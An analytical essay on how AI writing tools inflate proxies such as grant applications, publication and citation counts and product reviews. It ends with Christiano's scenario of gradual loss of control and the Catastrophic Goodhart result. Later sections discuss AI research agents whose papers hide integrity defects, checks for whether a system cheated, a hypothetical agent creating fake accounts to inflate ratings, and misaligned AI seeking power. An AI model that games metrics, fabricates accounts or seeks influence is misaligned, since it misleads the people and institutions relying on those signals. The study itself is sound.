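The broadest data come from 12 funders surveyed by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024, and 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies growth of about 34% in 2025 alone. James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, thinks AI probably caused a significant part of the rise because applications began increasing soon after ChatGPT's launch. But most of the increase came in 2025, which is consistent with both improving models and the upheaval in US science. Wilsdon and his co-author Geraint Rees acknowledge that they cannot yet pinpoint AI's role, according to Times Higher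 Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

### AI text in proposals and the chance of funding

Rejected proposals are usually confidential, so researchers can rarely compare them with successful ones. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,100 proposals to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of US science. The proposals came from two large US universities and covered 2021 to 2025. The study also used the public abstracts of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies had awarded.

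To estimate AI use, Qian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and recorded how the word frequencies changed. They then estimated the share of sentences in each later abstract that AI had modified. Abstracts from 2023 onwards fell into two groups, one with shares near zero and the other with shares around 10–15%.

The study also measured how closely each abstract resembled those of projects the same agency had funded the year before. Software turned each abstract into a list of numbers representing its content, and the abstract's distinctiveness score was its average distance from the earlier abstracts. The analysis compared each researcher's proposals with one another, so stable differences in talent or style between researchers could not have produced the results.

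| Moving from low to high AI use (25th to 75th percentile) | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | about 4 percentile points lower | about 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | about 4 percentage points higher | no significant link |
| Papers from funded projects | about 5% more | no significant link |

Four percentage points is a large difference when the overall success rate at NIH is between 13% and 19%. The difference could mean that AI helps people explain good projects or makes ordinary ones look better. The extra papers are weak evidence for the first explanation, because they were not among the most highly cited and because someone who uses a model to write proposals may also use one to write papers.

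The later proposals are probably less distinctive because they describe more familiar projects, not just because of their wording. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts without changing the science, the abstracts' distinctiveness scores barely changed. A model may steer researchers toward safe ideas, or researchers may use models more when the project is already safe. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only abstracts.

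Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, used a simpler method. He searched 221,425 funded abstracts from NIH, NSF and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) for 68 words and phrases that language models overuse, and counted them. The last column gives an estimate of how many more abstracts than expected used these markers at a rate that was rare before ChatGPT. The lower figure uses the top 1% of earlier abstracts as the cut-off, and the higher one uses the top 5%.

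| Funder | Markers per 100,000 words before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change | Excess abstracts with many markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 275 | 417 | +52% | 4.0–8.4% |
| NIH | 267 | 339 | +27% | 1.4–3.7% |
| UKRI | 224 | 344 | +54% | 2.8–6.8% |

The rate has recently fallen at NSF and UKRI but kept rising at NIH. A fall doesn't necessarily mean that people use AI less, because newer models may use fewer of these words and writers may have learned to remove them. Applicants who edit AI-written text carefully may also evade NIH's restriction on it. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans "impossible to enforce".

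### Caps and whom they hurt

Like arXiv's limit on submissions, NIH's cap works without recognising AI text, but it leaves applicants free to spread proposals over more names. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that NIH counts an application against every principal investigator on it but not against co-investigators. The head of a laboratory who has used up six applications could therefore name a junior colleague as principal investigator on a seventh and join it as a co-investigator. NIH has also proposed capping how many research project grants one person can hold at once, according to its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026).

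The cap penalises real collaboration because a joint application counts towards each leader's limit of six a year. Three researchers who lead every project jointly can submit six applications a year between them, while the same three working separately can submit 18. The cap also hurts people with several good projects and those who need more than one attempt, because a resubmission counts as another application.

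Limiting how many applications each person can submit cannot stop more people from applying. The ERC already allows each researcher only one proposal under evaluation at a time, with few exceptions, according to the University of Worcester's *ERC eligibility update ahead of grants opening from July 2026*. The 7,710 Starting Grant applications therefore came from about as many applicants.

The ERC can also bar people whose proposals score badly from reapplying, which restores some of the deterrent against sending weak ones. Applicants with the lowest grade, C, have had to wait two years and those with a B one year, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists push back against stricter European Research Council grant application rules*. In April 2026 the ERC's president, Maria Leptin, announced longer bans to relieve reviewers. More than 1,000 researchers signed a protest letter within three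 days, as Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* reports. The letter argued that limiting access to Europe's most successful research instrument would send the wrong signal. A critic quoted by The Transmitter said the longer bans discourage researchers from proposing very exciting projects, because the penalty for failure would be too great. By the end of the month Leptin (2026) had dropped the plan for most grants.

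### Lotteries and shorter proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers choose a group of good proposals and the funder draws the winners at random. Further polish doesn't improve the chances of a proposal that is already good enough to enter the draw, and reviewers don't have to rank proposals that they can barely tell apart. Applicants can still game the selection of the group, and an outstanding proposal may lose to a merely good one.

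A grant lottery selects for quality only through the threshold for entering it. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, by Bulla and Mikula, reports that the share of proposals scoring below the 70% quality threshold in the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for postdoctoral researchers fell from about 20% to about 5%. A draw among the other 95% would favor whoever submitted the most proposals, so a lottery with a low threshold also needs a limit on proposals per applicant.

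Shorter proposals give reviewers less to read. Since its 2026 calls, the European Research Council (ERC) has judged first-stage applications on a short part of the proposal plus the applicant's CV and track record, according to the University of Macedonia's *ERC Work Programme*. But a short proposal is also quicker to generate, and it gives reviewers less evidence about the project, so the applicant's record is likely to count for more.

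Rees and Wilsdon want funders to go further and judge mainly the researchers and their past work, with AI helping to compare them. A track record takes longer to fake than a proposal, but it includes publications and citations, which paper mills and citation mills already sell. Newcomers would also have less to show, and Rees and Wilsdon warn that such systems could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

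## What the cases share and who does the optimising

In all six cases, language models have made writing much easier, but something else still takes time, effort or money. In the table's last column, a proxy is described as having lost meaning only if there is evidence, beyond a rise in volume, that it has become a worse guide to what it stands for.

| Case | Proxy | What it stands for | Cost that AI cut | Cost that remains | Main response | Measured loss of meaning |
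|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Position in the results | Usefulness to the searcher | Writing pages | A site that Google trusts | Spam rules and frequent updates | In a simulation, not in live results |
| Publication counts | Number of papers | Contribution to knowledge | Writing up and rewording | Acceptance by a journal | Stricter rules for public datasets | Partly, through duplicates and weak findings |
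| Citation counts | Citations and h-index | Usefulness to other researchers | Making fake papers look real | Getting them indexed or published | Curated databases, some deletions | For some individuals, not overall |
| Peer review | Acceptance | Quality of the research | Writing papers and reviews | Convincing an expert | Caps, bans and quick rejections | For polished prose, not for acceptance |
| Product reviews | Star rating | Quality of the product | Writing the review | Accounts and purchases | Tracking reviewers' behaviour | Yes before AI, but AI's own effect is unclear |
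| Grants | Panel's view of a proposal | Promise of the project | Drafting the proposal | A track record | Caps and shorter proposals | Not shown |

The last column has few firm entries because measuring a loss takes an independent measure of quality, which institutions rarely have. The clearest loss is in a signal that nobody officially counts, the complexity of a paper's prose. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). Longer words and sentences went with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference followed the same pattern. Publication is only a proxy for quality, though.

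### Loud and quiet gaming

The people who run a system soon notice gaming when somebody has to handle each item before it counts, because the extra items fill a queue, as they did at arXiv and the ERC. Gaming is harder to notice when software does the counting. Google Scholar adds a planted citation to a profile without anyone approving it, and a product with 72 fake reviews looks popular. The same papers can cause obvious problems in one place and go unnoticed in another. Formulaic health papers swamped some journals, but at a university that counts publications, they just make an employee look productive.

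Loud gaming doesn't necessarily ruin the proxy, because people can catch the fakes as they work through the queue. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues found that editors rejected 70% of the most heavily AI-written manuscripts without review and invited revisions of only 3%. For manuscripts with little or no AI text, the figures were 44% and 12%. The main harm there is the time editors lose. Quiet gaming takes much less of people's time but can last longer. Google, for example, removed the Granada citations only after the researchers had published their experiment.

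Who can change the rule also matters. arXiv imposed its cap on every submitter in a single day, and Google can change its ranking system at any time. Nobody can change how citation counts are used in the same way, because thousands of hiring and promotion committees decide separately how much weight to give them. Even an organisation that sets its own rules can meet resistance, as the ERC did when researchers forced it to drop most of its longer bans.

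Gaming is probably hardest to correct when it is quiet and the proxy has many separate users. This is true of citation counts, and of publication counts once the papers are in print. Search rankings can also be gamed quietly, but one company controls them and has the data and money to look for gaming.

### How much of the change AI caused

People gamed most of these proxies before ChatGPT, and the surge in formulaic health papers had already begun by then. Extending the old trend gives a simple estimate of what AI added. If arXiv's submissions had kept growing as they did in the eight years to September 2024, it would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. It actually received about 15,700 more than that.

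telescoper attributes most of arXiv's growth to AI, but the calculation cannot confirm this. AI is a research subject as well as a writing tool, and a boom in the subject would raise submissions even if everyone wrote by hand. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI fields for this reason. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first paper whose abstract showed signs of it, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who showed no such signs. Adoption went with 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

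Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this method can find a rise where none exists. Suppose an author posts an average of one paper a month, at random, and a useless detector flags 15% of all papers by chance. The month before the author's first flagged paper must contain no flagged papers, so it tends to have fewer papers than average. Its expected output is 0.85 papers, while later months average 1. Output therefore seems to jump by 18%, although the author's underlying publication rate hasn't changed.

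Renault and colleagues then replaced the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI use, and also ran the detector on an earlier period. The table converts their average estimates into percentages.

| What set the "adoption" date | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Random flags | 35% |
| The AI detector, applied before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

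Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the problem was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. The size of the false jump depends on how many papers the rule flags, so they compared their detector with random flags set to the same rate. The detector's estimate was still about 13% higher, or 20% higher with a stricter definition of AI use. They also added authors who had not yet adopted AI to the comparison group, so that the same false jump appeared in both groups, and this left a rise of about 7%. Similar tests on data from before ChatGPT found no effect.

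The link between AI use and output therefore seems real but smaller than the original figures suggested. It may not be causal, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, because someone with several papers to finish has more reason to start using a model. Their data end in June 2024, before most of the recent surge. arXiv doubled, but it would have grown by only a fifth if every author had posted 20% more papers.

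Gartenberg and colleagues tested the role of incentives. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas introduced a ranking of business schools by their papers in selected journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals, which suggests that they had begun to reward such publications. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar records before 2005. After ChatGPT's launch, submissions with substantial AI text rose more at the first 48. The results were similar without mainland China and Hong Kong. This measure of incentives is noisy, because a school may have published more after 2005 simply because it was growing.

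The score model predicts this pattern. Gaming equals vt/c, so the same fall in cost increases gaming more where the reward is larger. The formula also means nobody can divide the blame neatly between AI and incentives. If the reward doubles and the cost halves, gaming rises from 1 unit to 4. Either change alone would raise it to 2, so one of the three extra units exists only because both happened.

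A study with a good counterfactual would measure AI use separately from output, ideally by giving a tool to a random group of people who face the same incentives as everyone else. Research on the release of the cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com came closer to this than any study of academic papers. Indirect measures of AI use are risky. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) warns that the country of an author's institution does not measure the author's English or use of AI. Timing alone is also weak evidence of AI's effect. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that claims of no effect became much rarer in papers after ChatGPT's release, but other things changed over the same years.

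The study would also need a measure of quality that fluent prose does not affect, such as whether other researchers can reproduce the result. It would have to track the whole system as well as individuals, because one author's extra paper may displace another author's from a journal.

At *Organization Science*, manuscripts with more AI text were rejected more often, but Gartenberg and colleagues found no significant link when they compared manuscripts by the same author. This suggests that the heaviest AI users tend to submit weaker papers with or without AI, so AI may lower average quality mainly by helping them submit more papers.

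### Whether cheaper checking can keep up

AI can lower the cost of checking as well as the cost of writing. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model peer review as a race between the two. They define "verification pressure" as

Λ = RC/B,

where R is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C is the cost of a decisive check on one claim, and B is the total capacity for checking. Ambiguous evidence raises C. If a $50 check is only half as decisive as it should be, its effective cost is $100.

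When Λ is 1 or less, reviewers can check everything. Above 1, they can check only a share q = 1/Λ, and they judge the rest by cheap signals such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose. (In this model, q is the share of claims checked, not quality.) A paper's score S is its true value T plus an error Δ from the cheap signals, and the error matters less when checks are common:

S = T + (1 − q)Δ.

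If the error is independent of true value, the correlation between score and true value is

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is Var(Δ)/Var(T). You and colleagues call ρ "truth-coupling". The formula blends checking and cheap signals in every score. If reviewers instead check some papers fully and others not at all, the same calculation gives (1 − q) without the square, and the correlation is lower. The table shows both versions with r = 5.

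| Verification pressure | Share checked | Correlation if every score is a blend | Correlation if checks are all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Authors also respond to how often reviewers check. In the model, a researcher puts a share e of their effort into work that would survive a check and spends the rest on looking good. The researcher chooses e to maximise

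f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f(e) is the return on real work and γ is the return on looking good when nobody checks. Honest effort falls to zero when (1 − q)γ is at least f′(0), the return on the first bit of real work.

Suppose f(e) = e − e²/2, so that f′(0) = 1. If half of all claims are checked and γ = 0.8, the researcher puts 60% of their effort into real work. If AI raises γ to 2, that share falls to zero, and restoring it to 60% would require checking 80% of claims. The collapse can begin while a journal's reputation is still excellent, because the reputation reflects past papers.

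You and colleagues expect this collapse if claims keep multiplying and imitation keeps getting easier while checking capacity stays fixed. They expect checking to prevent it if AI keeps verification pressure low enough that real work remains worthwhile. Pressure stays constant when the effort per check, relative to capacity, falls by the same factor as the number of claims rises. If AI produced ten times as many claims and cut the effort per check to a fifth, pressure would still double. If claims only doubled, the same improvement would reduce pressure by 60%.

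Whether AI helps also depends on what it does. You et al. give the example of a paper that reports a 0.5% gain on an image-recognition benchmark. A model trained to imitate reviewers might praise the paper's novelty and point out missing citations. A model used as an auditor would rerun the code with different random starting values to see whether the gain survives. Only the auditor adds checking capacity. By this standard, the proposal in *Fighting Fire with Fire* to use language models as front-line reviewers would help only if their reviews contained evidence that people could inspect. You et al. also recommend random audits after acceptance, since even rare audits make a fragile result risky to publish.

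The model simplifies a great deal by treating a check as perfect and scientific value as a single number. The collapse it predicts depends on γ growing large. If γ stays below f′(0), researchers keep doing some real work even when nobody checks. You et al. say they would be wrong if scores stayed closely tied to true value in fields with high pressure and noisy signals.

Checking works best when there is something to run. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that easily produced code usually leads to progress because programs must run and pass strong tests, whereas most scientific claims face no such tests. A computer can confirm a mathematical proof, but Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication whose computer-checked statement did not match the theorem in the text. Judgements of value are even harder to check.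 Evans asked scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with their ratings. Training a model on those ratings improved agreement considerably.

This limits how far the argument extends to the other cases. Software can confirm that a cited paper exists, but it can't determine why the author cited it. It also can't check whether a reviewer liked a product, or the results of an experiment that a grant applicant has only proposed.

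Checks can become targets too. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns of "rigor signaling", in which authors concentrate on the signs of good method that reviewers reward and neglect theory and exploratory work. The paper cites an AI assistant that helped authors complete a checklist for the 2024 NeurIPS conference. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could also pass its checks with invented justifications. The paper recommends checks that produce evidence, such as a record of the code running, because a language model can easily generate a written explanation.

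### Writing tools and selection

Whoever or whatever pushes a proxy upward is the optimiser, and often this is a person who uses a model as a writing tool. The person picks the target, asks for the text and decides what to submit, while the model only reduces the effort each attempt takes. Cover letters, grant proposals and most AI-written product reviews seem to fit this description.

Pressure can also come from selection among many attempts, even if no attempt is better than the others. If F(x) is the chance that one attempt scores x or less, the chance that the best of K independent attempts does so is F(x)^K, which shrinks as K grows. You and colleagues work this out for a heavy-tailed case in which most attempts gain little and a few gain a lot. If the chance of a gain above x is (1/x)³, with a minimum gain of 1, the median best gain rises as follows:

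| Attempts | Median best gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the best score rises more slowly, from about 1.5 standard deviations above average with ten attempts to 3.2 with a thousand. In both cases, the winner scores much higher than a typical attempt even though it is no better. Cheap generation and competition both raise the number of attempts, K, so the error in the scores can grow as reviewers fall further behind.

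Selection can lead to a metric being gamed even if nobody involved intends it. Journals that publish only significant results would select lucky findings even if every researcher tested a single pair of variables in good faith. Search engines can select lucky pages from a content farm in the same way.

Easily produced text and selection are enough to cause the effects in the six cases. The Granada researchers and the Facebook sellers inflated their scores without using a language model. In the CHASE simulation of search rankings, a fixed procedure chose what to change and the models only carried out requests, yet the winning features still became a poorer guide to quality.

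### Agents that write whole papers

An agentic model told to raise a score can do both the writing and the selection, making an attempt, checking the result and trying again without a person in between. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one such system, the AI Scientist, which thinks up ideas, searches the literature, plans experiments, analyses the results, writes the paper and reviews it. Its developers submitted papers to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' consent. One of three papers from the second version scored above the acceptance threshold, according to *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026).

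Agents now produce papers in bulk. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that a fully automated paper can cost as little as $15, a small fraction of what paper mills charge, although such systems don't yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences. The automated system FARS wrote 166 papers on 67 topics in its first public run. Experts reviewed 140 of them, and *FARS* (2026) describes the output as reviewable and occasionally strong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that groups of agents produced more in a few weeks than its authors expected they could review in months.

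Google's ScientistTwo comes closest to an agent told to raise a score. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it 107 research problems from recent leading papers, and it beat the best human result on 86. Two AI reviewers rated its papers above the average for accepted papers at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. An audit included rerunning the code and checking for ways the system might have cheated, and it confirmed that all 1,814 references existed. Optimising hard for a proxy can therefore produce real improvements when someone checks the results thoroughly.

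Without such checks, the papers can look better than they are. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), general-purpose agents wrote 117 papers, which looked competitive when reviewers saw only the manuscripts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). None met all the criteria scientists had set. Someone who reads only the manuscript would miss many such defects, much as the reviewer of a single NHANES paper cannot see the other tests.

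Given these results, whether the six cases happened without any agentic model depends on when the data were collected. The claim holds for much of the strongest evidence. He and colleagues' data on fake reviews end in 2020, the count of single-factor NHANES papers ends in October 2024, and Kusumegi and colleagues' preprint data end in June 2024. The claim is much less safe for the papers arXiv received in 2026, some of which agents probably wrote. Nobody knows how many, because detectors of AI prose cannot distinguish work directed by a person from work directed by an agent. The systems described here all write research papers, so they are poor evidence of whether agents run content farms or review campaigns.

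### Delegated goals and aims of their own

An agent that carries out a whole project is still working towards a goal that somebody gave it. In the largest experiment of this kind, 936 agents worked in 35 laboratories for twelve weeks. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), people chose the topics and budgets and set up the hardware but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded their own journal. Torres reports that their studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and lower on novelty in blinded comparisons.

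Founding a journal shows that the agents took initiative in pursuing a goal, but not that they wanted anything beyond it. They also did not always protect their results. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* gave agents more freedom by letting them choose the question, and all five runs produced a finished paper, but people had still set the task of producing one.

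Evidence that an agent had aims of its own would include continuing to raise a citation count after its user had told it to stop, or trying to raise the count while working on an unrelated task. None of the six cases depends on behaviour like this. An agent told to improve a shop's ratings might decide to create fake accounts that its user never mentioned. That would be serious misconduct, but the agent would still be pursuing the user's goal.

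A star rating loses the same amount of information whoever inflates it, but the remedies differ. If an agent is pursuing a goal its user delegated, a fine or a ban can change what the user asks for next time, provided someone can find that user. If the agent has its own aims, punishing the user would not be enough, and someone would have to change or stop the agent.

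## Whether this pressure could become catastrophic

Some researchers expect pressure on proxies to cause far more harm than weak papers in journals. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how it could lead people to lose control over the direction of society, without a sudden crisis or a hostile machine. Christiano led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, or getting them to try to do what people want.

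### Getting what you measure

Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote can't do this, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano gives several other pairs of goals that differ in the same way.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
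|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

Machine learning works by trying huge numbers of strategies and repeating whatever scores well, so it should help far more with goals that are easy to measure. At first, people would notice when a proxy failed and would improve it or add a rule against the abuse. As the economy grew more complex, they would need AI to find and fix the faults, and that AI would also be pursuing a measurable goal. Companies chasing profit would increasingly manipulate their customers and capture their regulators. Eventually, attempts at reform would meet resistance from millions of systems pursuing simple goals of their own.

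People would also be getting richer for a while, so they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a rich person whose orders never lead to anything and who can't find out who is responsible.

All this is Part I of the scenario. Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which none of the six cases involves. But Christiano has since said that power-seeking by misaligned AI is the main way the failure in Part I would become permanent. Without it, Part I explains how people might lose control, but it is less clear why they couldn't regain it.

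### The argument in steps

The claim that the six cases are an early instance of this scenario rests on five premises:

1. Institutions steer by proxies because they can't directly measure what they want.
2. AI makes raising a proxy easier relative to raising the thing it stands for.
3. People use AI in this way, and the proxies become less informative.
4. As AI does more of society's work, the same will happen to proxies that steer vital systems.
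5. Repairs won't keep up with the damage.

The first three describe the present and the last two are predictions, so someone could accept that the cases show Christiano's mechanism operating and still doubt that it will lead to anything much worse.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is about the gap between the cost of gaming and the cost of real work, so it can be true even if AI also helps with real work. Suppose a point of real quality costs a researcher $100 and a point of gaming costs $50. If AI cuts these costs to $50 and $5, real work becomes cheaper, but gaming falls from half the cost of real work to a tenth. A shift like this has probably happened with polished text. Gaming can stay expensive where someone reruns the code or a computer checks the proof.

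The evidence for the third premise is uneven. Cover letters and the ranking signals in the CHASE simulation became less informative, but no study has shown the same for grant proposals or journal acceptance.

The cases also differ from the scenario in who searches for strategies. In Christiano's account, machine learning tries out strategies and keeps the successful ones, whereas in most of the cases people do this and AI only writes the text. CHASE comes closest to the scenario, because a program repeatedly copied whatever the top-ranked pages had in common.

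### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

The phrase "catastrophic Goodhart" can make the last two premises look better supported than they are. It refers to a mathematical result about selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write a proxy as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value and X is error. An evaluator keeps only the items whose U is above some bar. The question is what happens to their average V as the bar rises.

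Kwa and colleagues prove two results about what happens as selection gets stricter, when true value V and error X are independent. If large errors become rare very quickly, as on a bell curve, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected items rises without limit. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V falls back to what it would be with no selection. An item can get a very high score from one extreme value or from two fairly high ones. With bell curves, two fairly high values are more likely, so the selected items have plenty of true value, but with heavy-tailed error, the most likely explanation is a single enormous error.

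Suppose V follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator keeps the top 0.1%. If X has the same distribution, the selected items average about 4.8 on the proxy, and half of that, about 2.4, is true value. Suppose instead that X is 100 for one item in a thousand and 0 for the others. The items with an X of 100 fill the top 0.1%, and because X is independent of V, their average V is about 0.

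| Share selected | Average V if error follows a bell curve | Average V if error is 100 once in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0 |

When the error is rare, selecting the top 1% works very well because nine in ten of the selected items have no error. Tightening the cutoff to 0.1% leaves only items with the error. An evaluator who had seen good results at 1% would have no reason to expect this.

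The example only approximates a heavy tail, because the error can't exceed 100. If the bar were even higher, the evaluator would start to select the best of the lucky items, and the top 0.01% would have an average V of about 1.8. A truly heavy-tailed error has no ceiling, so the average V would stay near 0.

"Catastrophic" here means the selection achieved nothing. Thomas and Kwa chose the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill while learning another. If a university's hiring metric failed in this way, the university would in effect be hiring by lottery. This would be wasteful and unfair to the best candidates, but the new staff would still be as good as the average applicant.

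In the other sense, a catastrophe is a lasting disaster for society, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The theorem implies a disaster of this kind only if choosing at random would be disastrous. Random choice could be disastrous where people use a metric to decide which chemical plants are safe to run, but not where they use one to decide which papers to publish.

### How well the theorem fits deliberate gaming

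It is unclear how often errors are heavy-tailed enough for the theorem to apply. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, on 30,000 random strings and 16,000 more realistic texts. Apart from one ambiguous result, the scores looked light-tailed. Yet in an earlier experiment that they cite, optimising too hard for a reward model's score made real performance worse. They attribute this to error and true value not being independent.

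Citation counts are more likely to have heavy-tailed errors, since one scientist can gain two thousand suspicious citations in a year. But real scientific influence also varies enormously. If influence has the heavier tail, the theorem's result is reversed, and the most-cited scientists really are influential.

Independence is a particularly poor assumption for deliberate gaming. A random error affects good and bad work alike, but people choose whether to cheat, and those with weak work often have more to gain. Suppose that in the example only items with below-average V can have the error of 100. The top 0.1% then have an average V of about −0.8, which is worse than choosing at random. If only above-average items can have the error, the average is 0.8.

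Selection can also fail with light-tailed errors if the errors depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only items of middling quality have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from those items, so raising the cutoff cannot lift quality beyond the top of the middle range. A ranking of researchers would behave this way if the best didn't bother to game it and the worst didn't know how.

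One remedy is to limit how high a score can go. An index that counted at most ten citations per paper would reduce the benefit of buying citations in bulk, but it would also give a discovery that thousands of researchers use no more credit than a paper cited ten times. Kwa and colleagues similarly warn that a stock-trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

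### Dantzig's diet and the missing evidence

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) raises three objections to Part I. The first is that, historically, people try a new method on everything but soon notice where it fails and stop, usually before it does much harm. One example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

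Dantzig had advantages that people who run a metric often lack. He saw the diet before anyone followed it, and he didn't need an expert to tell him that 500 gallons of vinegar was a mistake. A paper linking one vitamin to one illness looks sensible until someone checks how many other links were tested. In the six cases, someone also usually profits from the metric's flaw, so blocking one kind of fake gives that person a reason to find another. Still, some institutions did respond as Dantzig did. PLOS saw what authors were doing with public health data and began rejecting nearly all such papers.

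The second objection is that by the end of the 2010s companies were using machine learning widely, yet the scenario had not visibly begun. The six cases now supply part of the missing evidence by showing that people use AI to inflate proxies on a large scale and that a few of those proxies have become less informative. They provide much less evidence that the damage will spread to vital systems or happen faster than people can repair it.

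One reply to the critique is that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of US working hours in August 2024. The share must have risen a lot since then, but it is still far from 90%. If this reply is right, the lack of visible harm in 2019 was no evidence against the scenario, but visible harm in 2026 is also only weak evidence for it.

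Another reply points to social media. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks can learn to push its users toward extreme views, because people who hold such views are easier to predict. This is closer to Christiano's mechanism than the six cases are, because the algorithm itself searches for ways to raise the metric. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attributing harms to social media is extremely hard and that the research remains contested. The gaming in the six cases is much better documented.

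The third objection is that it is unclear why the scenario singles out measurability. Machine learning also does better with large datasets and has trouble with cause and effect, and either limitation could be the basis for a story of decline. The cases suggest that measurability is too broad a category. A star rating and a computer-checked proof are both easy to measure, but only the star rating is easy to fake. The difference between how hard something is to fake and how hard it is to check seems to predict trouble better than measurability does.

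### Whether it has already happened

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked in response to Christiano's post whether Part I was about the future or described current events as a gradual collapse. He thought the problem was older than machine learning, but that machine learning had made it much worse. The six cases support his view that the problem is older, since much of the gaming began before ChatGPT.

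If proxies have been failing for decades and societies have coped, societies may go on coping, which can count against the scenario. Christiano expects the early stages to look like ordinary institutional failure, such as corporate lobbying or officials who serve themselves, and this makes the scenario hard to test. A better test would be whether institutions are taking increasingly long to repair their proxies. The six cases show no clear trend. arXiv responded within about two years of its submissions starting to grow faster, while Google Scholar has left much the same weakness open since at least 2012.

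People who find Part I plausible also disagree about what it would be like to live through. One reader imagined that everyone alive would have a great life but little influence over the long-term future. Others expected daily life to get worse. Christiano thinks people would probably become richer in absolute terms while their share of influence shrank, so rising living standards would not reliably indicate that things were going well.

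### Whether AI would repair the damage

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that society could stay in the condition Part I describes, and expects it to move to one of two extremes. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and largely reverse harms such as manipulation by click-maximising feeds. If people had lost the power to do that, the decline would continue to a near-total loss of control.

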